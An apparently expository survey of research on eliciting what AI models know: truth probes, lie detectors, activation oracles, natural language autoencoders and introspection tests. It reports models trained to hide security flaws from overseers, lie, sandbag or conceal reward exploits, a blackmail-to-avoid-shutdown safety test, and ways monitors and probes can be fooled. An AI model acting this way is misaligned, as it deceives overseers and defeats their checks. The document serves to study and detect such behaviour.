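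One winner proposed that similar situations should get similar answers. Suppose a thief makes ten attempts, raising the screen faster each time, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. An honest reporter describes the ninth and tenth attempts in much the same way, but a simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The proposal works if similar situations produce similar activations in the predictor. If the predictor instead stores its beliefs as something like sentences, adding the equivalent of "not" barely changes the activations but greatly changes the situation they describe, so an honest reporter would also have to switch abruptly.

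The most common idea was to reward answers that help a second AI system with some task, because true information should be more useful than human guesses. But the reporter can pass information to the second system in a code unrelated to what its answers mean. For example, its claims about the far side of the Moon, which nobody in the vault can check, might encode the predictor's activations.

Other entrants suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors, so that each reporter has to change only slightly from the last. The first predictor might be simple enough that honesty is the easiest policy for its reporter to learn. But a later predictor may acquire an entirely new way of making predictions, and adding a simulator to the reporter could then be simpler than learning a second translation.

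The counterexamples show what a developer would have to establish about a predictor before relying on one of these methods. They don't show that the methods would fail on a real system, because they describe predictors that people may never build. Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at about 50%.

### Learning from better and worse evaluators

Instead of choosing between the reporters directly, developers could train the model on data from increasingly careful evaluators and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objects that it may extrapolate only to a somewhat better evaluator, who can still be fooled. Developers could also label each answer with the quality of its evaluator and then ask for a perfect evaluator's answer. But no perfect evaluator produced any of the training data, so training doesn't determine how the model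 responds to that label.

Harris and colleagues tried a version of this on a small scale. They showed a language model one-digit sums with a user's answer and trained it to judge whether the answer was correct. A label described how strongly the evaluator rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong answers. That reward ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, while correctly rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1. After training, when the label described an evaluator who gave no reward for false agreement, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels. The model learned to use the label well in six of the nine training runs, but not in the other three.

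The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than the problem of the vault. Whenever the reward for false agreement was below 1, the model already earned more by telling the truth, so training with fairly good evaluators had rewarded honesty before the model encountered the ideal one. The rewards also came from researchers who knew the sums, whereas in the vault no evaluator in the series can see behind the screen.

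*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing how training data expresses claims. Most text would become a record of what somebody said, such as "the inspector wrote that the tank was clean". The plain form, "the tank was clean", would be reserved for measurements, computations, proofs and hypotheses whose probability the model has to estimate. A user who asked a question in the plain form should then get an estimate of the truth instead of a prediction of what people would say.

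This lets the wording of a question distinguish a request for the honest answer from a request for the simulated one, which ordinary training does not do. It is harder to get the model to treat the plain form as being about the world when it has seen few direct measurements on a subject. Bengio and colleagues expect it to do so because one fact can explain many statements. For example, bacteria in the tank would explain a laboratory result, a customer's complaint and a doctor's note. But a misconception shared by the laboratory, the customer and the doctor could also explain them. Bengio and colleagues treat their expectation as an assumption that needs testing, and they specify what rewriting the data must achieve but don't give a finished method. They also concede that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network might contain beliefs that it cannot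 put into words.

To test any of these ideas, researchers need models that they know are hiding information. Finke, de Montjoye and Bethge (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to find security flaws in code and to withhold them when the overseer seemed not to know the answer.

### When more evaluators help

If one engineer can be wrong about 30 of the 100 harder snippets, the developers might ask three engineers and take a majority vote. A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters (Condorcet's theorem), but the improvement here depends on which snippets each engineer gets wrong.

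| Panel of three | Snippets the majority gets wrong |
|---|---|
| All three misjudge the same 30 | 30 |
| Each misjudges 30%, independently | about 22 |
| Each misjudges a different 30 | 0 |
| Two misjudge the same 30, and the third runs the code and is always right | 30 |

If all three engineers make the same mistakes, an evaluation simulator still gets approval on every snippet, and an honest model on only 70. The extra engineers have raised the cost and perhaps the developers' confidence, but training still rewards the simulator more than the honest model.

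A larger panel reduces random errors. But if most engineers overlook a certain fault, a majority vote will miss it even more often than a single engineer would. Voting then makes the mistake more consistent, and a model can learn to imitate consistent mistakes.

In the last row of the table, one engineer knows the answer because she ran a test, but the other two outvote her. Her test improves the labels only if the developers let its result override the vote. The developers should therefore ask evaluators for their verdicts and how they reached them. Where evaluators disagree, the developers can run a test or leave the snippet out of training.

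The same applies to a panel of AI reporters. Several entrants for the Alignment Research Center's prizes suggested training many reporters and keeping those that agree. If every reporter simulates the same engineer, they will agree on all 30 of her mistakes. If a few are honest, they will disagree with the rest, and selecting for agreement may discard them.

People can sometimes give an evaluator better access to the facts without new instruments. Christiano and colleagues suggest that one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the result herself. Suppose there are 100 weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could think of. She exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now scores badly, but one that imitates an extremely thorough person, who checks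 all 100, scores perfectly. Even the reporter with the perfect score would miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands. AI assistants could extend what people understand, though the predictor may learn things with less computation than any assistant needs to explain them.

An instrument can do more. Friedl and colleagues would represent Johann Galle's telescope as a new arrow in the diagram, from Neptune to his judgement. More astronomers with the same calculations would not have added that arrow. In the code example, the developers could pick ten of the 100 harder snippets at random and test them thoroughly enough to establish whether they work. A simulator that is wrong about 30 of the 100 would get all ten right only about 2% of the time, so the test would probably expose it. If nobody can run such a test, the developers can still examine the model's activations for what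 it believes, without relying on its answers.

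## Can researchers read a model's beliefs from its internal states?

The simplest tool for reading a model's activations is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise one property. A *truth probe* estimates whether a statement the model has just processed is true.

### How to train a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, started with simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", each with a label for true or false. They fed the statements to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, and recorded the activation at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. In this model an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. For each layer, they subtracted the average activation μ from the statement's activation *h* and trained a probe of the form

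*p*(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·(*h* − μ))).

Here *w* is a list of weights, and *w*·(*h* − μ) means multiplying each number in *h* − μ by its weight and adding up the results. If *h* − μ had only two numbers, 1 and 0.5, and the weights were 2 and −1, the sum would be 1.5 and the probability 0.82. Training adjusts the weights until true statements get high probabilities and false statements get low probabilities, while the model itself stays the same. The weights define what researchers call a *truth direction* in the space of activations.

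Researchers then test the probe on new statements. They usually report its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 matches random guessing, and 1 is perfect. A score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

A probe can score almost perfectly on new statements of the kind it was trained on without having learned to detect truth. In layers 4 to 10, the probe trained on plain statements about cities did so, but it scored about 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". It had apparently learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together, which matches the truth only when the statement isn't negated. In the middle layers, probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones. For arithmetic, probes worked only in later layers, so a probe that fails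 may just be reading the wrong layer.

### Searching for truth without labels

An ordinary truth probe needs people to label statements as true or false, but they may not know the answers they most want from a model. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called *contrast-consistent search*. It looks for a direction in the model's internal states along which a statement and its negation get opposite values.

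For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text that ended in "Yes" and another that ended in "No". They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text, and did the same for "No", so that a probe could not simply read the last word. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", and training minimises the average of

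(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. This is also true of a probe that always outputs 0.5, so the right-hand term penalises uncertain outputs. A probe that gives 0.5 for both texts has a loss of 0.25, one that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, and one that gives 1 and 0 has a loss of zero.

The method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, excluding one model that had trained on most of the test questions. When Burns and colleagues tried to mislead a model called UnifiedQA by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a model's activations can contain a correct answer when its output is wrong.

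The result was weaker evidence that the method had found truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could track whether the question has an even number of letters. If it does, the probe gives 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text, and otherwise the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and are fully decisive, so the loss is zero, even though the probe has learned nothing about which answers are true.

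The proof shows that such probes can exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does. They took movie reviews for a model to classify as positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes instead perfectly distinguished prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and attributed to her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes learned Alice's opinion. A probe like this would have the same weakness as an evaluation simulator, because its output would reflect what somebody believes instead of what is true.

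### When is an internal state a belief?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting an internal state found by a probe as a representation of belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state matches the facts on questions the model should get right | Compare it with settled facts, such as the capital of France |
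| Coherence | The state fits together across rewordings, negations and combinations | Compare "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works on every subject | Train a probe on cities and test it on the sizes of numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the state when it answers | Change its value for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and ask what to take out in the rain |

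Accuracy alone is not enough to show that a probe detects truth, because other properties, such as being accepted by scientists, coincide with truth on any set of settled facts. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

Coherence is easier to test because researchers don't need to know the correct answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state cannot represent both "even" and "odd" as true. Contrast-consistent search relies on this idea, but the banana experiment shows that requiring coherence rules out little.

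The conditions of uniformity and use may conflict. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe for one kind generally worked on the others, and a single probe trained on all five and on several kinds of lie worked well on all of them. But changing the model's activations along a direction that worked across subjects made its answers slightly worse, while changing them along directions specific to one subject made it more confident in correct answers. Only the subject-specific directions, which were not uniform, showed signs of use. If this holds more widely, models may track truth in several ways, and there may be no single state that it makes sense to call belief.

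Herrmann and Levinstein accept that possibility. They claim only that calling a state a belief becomes more useful the better the state meets the conditions, not that models have beliefs.

### Truth or the expected answer?

A probe might help catch a model that lies. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. Other kinds of lie are harder to detect. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which a model had answered a science question and then switched to the answer that a self-described expert preferred. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these cases. Some of the switches may have been sincere, since an expert's opinion is evidence, but the probe trained on every kind of case did distinguish the switched answers from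 those the model had kept.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can fail even when the truth is easy to find in the activations. In the paper's game, the prompt tells a model that an access flag is set to 0 or 1, then a speaker asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs.

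In every conversation with an ally, the true value is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so the labels can't determine which of the two a probe has learned. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that is almost always wrong about the truth is almost always right about the expected answer. Its errors therefore don't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from it. A probe that Jayabahu trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

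Good results on familiar cases did not show whether a probe would work on other cases. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under one version of the instructions. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Developers who train a monitor only on answers they know to be honest could make this mistake. To avoid it, they need examples of lies labeled with the correct answers, which are hardest to get where they most need the monitor. The game was also unusually easy, because the prompt contained the flag's value and the successful probe may have read a stored copy of it. That probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating truth from the expected answer may not explain all of the improvement. The experiment shows that a probe's failure doesn't prove that a model has lost track of the truth.

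### Telling lies from mistakes

Outside such games, researchers need another way to establish that a model knew its statement was false. In an Anthropic study, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. As in the MASK benchmark, they check what the model believes by removing the pressure to lie and asking again.

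In one of Wang and colleagues' five settings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions in a neutral version and in a version where the user apparently wanted to cause harm. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each neutral question and kept the question only if at least 75% were correct, because a model that does worse without pressure may not know the answer. They counted a model as dishonest on a question if its accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points under pressure. If accuracy falls from 95% to 10%, for example, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation.

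This works less well if the context changes what the model believes as well as what it reports. Another version of Claude had learned to solve mathematics problems properly only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, it might have believed its wrong answers. Wang and colleagues quoted the solutions back to it, still without the password, and asked whether they contained false statements. Its judgements had an AUROC of 0.87, which suggests that it could usually recognise the errors. They also had the model write the user's next message. The simulated user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions, but also to 40% of the correct ones.

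In another setting, the researchers used a model's behaviour as evidence of what it knew. They trained the model to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing any ciphers. It followed new instructions in the same cipher, so it could evidently read them, and its denials contradicted what it knew.

Wang and colleagues used these labels to compare lie detectors. The simplest method, showing a model its own statement and asking whether it was false, had an average AUROC of 0.82. Extra training in honesty raised this to 0.88. Truth probes did badly in early tests on two of the settings, so the researchers dropped them. Yet for Claude Haiku 3.5, they found one internal feature, for "correct multiple-choice answer", that detected every lie in the test with harmful users. In that case, the activations contained enough information to detect the lies, but a feature for multiple-choice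 answers would not help detect most lies.

### Why matching the answers is not enough

Every probe interprets a network's states, and researchers select it because it makes the labelled answers come out right. Logicians have long known that this is a weak requirement. A set of sentences is true *under an interpretation* if the interpretation assigns things to its words in a way that makes every sentence true. In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved that in standard first-order logic, every consistent set of sentences has such an interpretation. This kind of truth, called model-theoretic truth, is therefore cheap. (A "model" in logic is an interpretation that makes the sentences true, and has nothing to do with language models.)

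Hilary Putnam gave a simple method for producing unwanted interpretations. Suppose a waterworks consists of a tank, a pump and a valve. Only the tank is contaminated, and the pump feeds the tank. Putnam's method shifts what each name refers to by one place in that list, and reinterprets the other words to match.

| Words | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the tank" | The tank | The pump |
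| "the pump" | The pump | The valve |
| "the valve" | The valve | The tank |
| "is contaminated" | Applies to the tank only | Applies to the pump only |
| "feeds" | Relates the pump to the tank | Relates the valve to the pump |

"The tank is contaminated" is still true, because "the tank" now refers to the pump and "is contaminated" now applies to the pump. "The pump feeds the tank" is also still true, and "the valve is contaminated" is still false. Every other sentence we can build from these words keeps its truth value too, so we cannot tell from a list of true sentences which interpretation is correct.

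The same problem arises if the tank, the pump and the valve are replaced with three patterns in a network's activations. If researchers require only that an interpretation make certain answers true, a scrambled interpretation can meet that requirement as well as the right one. It can even make false answers true, as long as they are consistent and the network has enough distinct states. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can in principle fit almost any set of labels for a thousand statements, including labels chosen by coin toss. Testing the probe on new statements would show that it had fit random labels, but not that it had learned what the operator believes if she also labeled the new statements.

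Contrast-consistent search has a small version of Putnam's problem. If we swap "true" and "false" throughout, a perfect probe still has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues decided which end of the direction to call "true" by checking which choice gave better accuracy. They also point out that conjunctions could settle the choice in principle. Joining a true statement and a false one with "and" makes a false statement, so the conjunction should be at the "false" end.

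The usual reply to Putnam is that words and states also have causes and effects. Bacteria in the tank change some of a system's states and not others, and some of the changed states lead it to close the tank. The permuted interpretation connects "contaminated" with the pump, which has no bacteria in it. Researchers can change the water and observe which state responds, then change that state and observe what the system does. Putnam objected that we could reinterpret the word "cause" along with the rest. His critics answer that causation itself, rather than any sentence about it, determines what a word or state refers to, just as a thermometer responds to heat whatever anyone means by "heat".

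A state's causal role narrows down what it could represent, but not always to one thing. As in Fodor's puzzle about dogs and badly lit horses, a state might respond to bacteria or just to cloudy water with little chlorine. To find out which, someone has to produce such water without bacteria and see whether the state still responds. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use matters here because it concerns what a state does, while accuracy and coherence concern which statements come out true.

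### Training a model to read activations

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models, called oracles, to answer any question about another model's activations. They gave the oracle a prompt with marked positions followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?", and added the other model's activations to the oracle's own at those positions. The training data contained about a million examples, including questions about a model's hidden instructions and tasks that involved predicting the words before or after an activation.

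They tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining a model's internals. For models that secretly followed a coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

An activation oracle may answer correctly without reading the model's beliefs. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, much as an outside reader would. The secret-word test guards against this because the word never appears in the text. Oracles can also make up answers. When Anthropic researchers asked one of theirs about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it invented a story about memorable brand names.

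### Translating an activation into words and back

In May 2026 the same researchers published a method that needs neither a question nor a correct description to learn from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The *verbaliser* receives an activation *h* and writes a short text about it, *z*. The *reconstructor* receives only the text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

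‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction.

The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by correcting its errors. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, with higher rewards for texts that lead to better copies.

The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the fraction is 0.7. Starting from plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so they first trained both networks on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This gave a fraction of 0.3–0.4, and the joint training raised it to 0.6–0.8. The researchers had asked Opus to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the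 text. Its summaries were therefore guesses, and they may have influenced every later explanation.

One test of the explanations used a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the next line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

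The explanations also contain false details. In the same example, one included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. An explanation of a passage about Korean history might get the subject right but name a source that was not in the passage. Claims about general themes were right more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for themes and give little weight to any single detail.

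### What good reconstruction proves

A good copy shows that the text contains much of the information in the activation, at least for a reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser. It doesn't show that people will understand the text correctly. Suppose the verbaliser writes "clean" whenever the activation encodes contamination, and "contaminated" whenever it encodes clean water. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, its copies are just as good, so the loss doesn't change. As in Putnam's permutation, the two networks use the words consistently but with the wrong meanings.

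Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was not in the exact wording or order. These tests might miss a code that consistently swaps one meaning for another, though, because a reconstructor that misreads "contaminated" could misread "polluted" and the French "contaminé" in the same way.

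Editing an explanation is a better test for swapped meanings. In one experiment, Opus's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd number. Opus usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and altered the activation to match, Opus gave odd numbers more often. If the two networks had used these words with their meanings swapped, the edit should have had the opposite effect. The couplet edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, but this edit mentioned no particular number, so the same objection doesn't apply. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of Opus.

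A better reconstruction score did not make an explanation's details more reliable. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly level during training while the copies improved. With a fraction of 0.6–0.8, the copies also miss 20–40% of the variation, and a belief that matters for safety could be in the missing part.

### When there is no answer to compare with

An explanation that attributes to the model a suspicion it never expressed is much harder to check than a claim about the prompt, which is easy to compare with the prompt itself. For example, in one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Some explanations described the situation as a constructed scenario, although Claude's output expressed no suspicion that it was.

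Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe whether Claude believed this, so they tested whether the explanations changed when the belief should. They examined the activations at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any explanation referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports such references in 16% of tests for destructive coding and 26% of problems in a popular programming benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations. At 50 explanations per conversation, that is fewer than about one false alarm in 5,000 explanations (if they are independent), so the verbaliser does not produce references to tests at random.

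But tests look different from ordinary conversations, and a verbaliser might detect the style of an exam question even if the model had drawn no conclusion from it. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance. Rewriting changes the style too, so this evidence has the same weakness.

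In their third test, the researchers left the prompts unchanged and altered Claude's activations. They used the difference between its activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this pattern to the activations made references to tests more common in the explanations, which shows only that the verbaliser can detect a pattern the researchers put there. Subtracting it was more informative, because references to tests became less common, which suggests that something like the pattern was already there. These results still don't mean that the percentages measure how strongly Claude believes it is being tested. In the blackmail test, Claude openly expressed suspicion more often than suspicion appeared in the explanations, apparently because 50 points are a small sample of a very long answer.

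Researchers can measure how well the method works by testing it on a model they have trained to hide something. In one test, they trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed quirks in the systems that graded it, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. According to Anthropic, an AI auditor that could read the explanations identified the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. Most attempts still failed, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

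An explanation can also point to something that researchers can check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had concluded that the user's first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data, and when they searched for it, they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

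## Can a model's reports about its own states be checked?

Asking Claude whether it suspects a test is much easier than decoding its activations, but it is hard to know how much to trust the answer. When the waterworks model reports that the drop in chlorine alarmed it, the operator can't check for alarm with a laboratory test, as they could check the chlorine level. Truth probes and natural language autoencoders are not yet reliable enough to be a substitute.

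The model could also answer convincingly without access to any internal state, because it has learned from human self-descriptions. Such an answer is called a *confabulation*, and people produce them too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour with plausible theories rather than by observing their mental processes. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues secretly swapped the option each participant had chosen for another. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

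Researchers can do something close to setting a particular thought in a language model and then asking the model about it, which a psychologist cannot do with a human brain. This gives researchers ground truth for at least some of the model's self-reports.

### Four conditions for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that a self-report must meet to demonstrate introspection.

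| Condition | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | A model claims to know something it doesn't know |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | A model calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to |
| Internality | The state affects the description through the model's internal processing, not through text it has already written | A model rereads its own strange answers and infers that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules |
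| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in the state before reporting it | Researchers stimulate a pattern for "love", and a model that has begun "I am thinking about" ends the sentence with "love" |

The last example is accurate, and the stimulated pattern caused the answer without passing through earlier text. But the pattern may have just made the word "love" more likely, and the model may not have registered that it was thinking about love until the word came out. Lindsey looked for indirect evidence of metacognitive representations by asking models whether they noticed an unexpected thought, because a push towards the word "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes".

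### A concept injection trial

To find a pattern that represents dust, Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 to talk about dust, recorded its activation just before it answered, and subtracted the average activation for other words. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials. He then added the dust pattern at one layer, from just before he asked "Do you detect an injected thought?" until the end of the answer. The model replied that dust seemed artificially prominent in its processing.

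A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, and it identified the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that mentions the concept first may have learned about the injection by reading its own output. This apparently happened when Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer. The model denied noticing anything, wrote the word in the middle of an unrelated sentence, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer.

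With the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. To test whether Opus claimed to notice a thought only as an excuse to talk about the injected concept, Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it had noticed nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

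These trials check only whether the model noticed something and what it named. The model may have made up the rest of its answer, such as the claim that the dust seemed "artificially" prominent.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Opus's answer to a question it didn't fit. When he asked about it, Opus called it an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into Opus's activations before that word, Opus accepted the answer as intentional. Its claim about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, as the grounding condition requires. The claim was still false in the ordinary sense, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

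### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Other researchers repeated the experiment on models whose parameters anyone can download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focused on Gemma3-27B.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
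|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not counted separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B without its refusal pattern | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| Gemma3-27B before post-training | 40–42% | not compared | 42% |

The rates for Qwen and Llama exclude garbled answers, and some of the control groups are small. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce no false alarms in 30 trials about a fifth of the time.

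When Qwen noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess. The models may sometimes name the right concept because the injection itself makes them more likely to write the injected word.

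They also asked Qwen questions whose answer was plainly no. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than either at that setting, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't account for the whole effect. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, so a detection rate means little without control questions like these.

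In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell an injected thought from an odd prompt. In some trials they changed no activations but told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't tell the two cases apart. The models may therefore be responding to anything unusual when they report an injection.

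Singh and colleagues think that introspection in the strong sense requires one of the model's states to represent another, and that accurate reports can't establish this. A simple rule could accurately print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large, but few people would call that introspection. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) disagree in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, where they count detecting an internal anomaly as introspective access if it meets Lindsey's conditions. An operator could use a reliable warning of either kind, but she couldn't learn from it why the model had blamed bacteria.

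### Testing reports against an unchanged run

Much less encouraging results came in August 2026 from Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Ferrara made over 78,000 measurements on eight open models from seven families, with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. The main test altered activations in one layer while a model processed an ordinary benchmark question, then asked whether its computation had changed. Three controls addressed other ways to get the answer right:

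- In *sham* runs, Ferrara changed nothing but asked the same question. This exposes models that always give the same answer.
- In *matched-damage* runs, a random change disturbed the model's predictions about as much as the deliberate one. A model that notices only general disruption will report both.
- In *text-only* runs, an unaltered copy of the model saw only the visible text. Whatever it could work out from the text, the altered model could have worked out too.

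To score the answers, let *H* be the proportion of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and *F* the proportion of sham runs in which it does. A measure from psychology called d-prime compares them:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. AUROC works as it does for truth probes, with altered and sham runs in place of true and false statements. For yes/no answers, with ties counted as half, it equals 0.5 + (*H* − *F*)/2.

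| How the model answers | *H* | *F* | *d′* | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| Usually "yes", whatever happened | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

A model that always says "yes" catches every change, so counting only its successes would give it a perfect score. But it also says "yes" when nothing has changed, so its hit rate (*H*) and false-alarm rate (*F*) are both 100%. Because *z*(100%) is infinite, researchers treat 100 out of 100 as 99.5 out of 100. This makes *z*(*H*) and *z*(*F*) both 2.58, and the difference between them zero.

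Ferrara's models behaved much like the last two rows. Qwen2.5-7B reported no change in almost every altered and sham run. Mistral-7B reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs in the eight-model test, and many of its other answers were unreadable. In a larger test of these two models, with 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007, or 14 extra reports of a change per 10,000 altered runs. Counting unreadable answers as failures to detect a change made *d′* negative, so even this tiny advantage depended on how Ferrara scored them.

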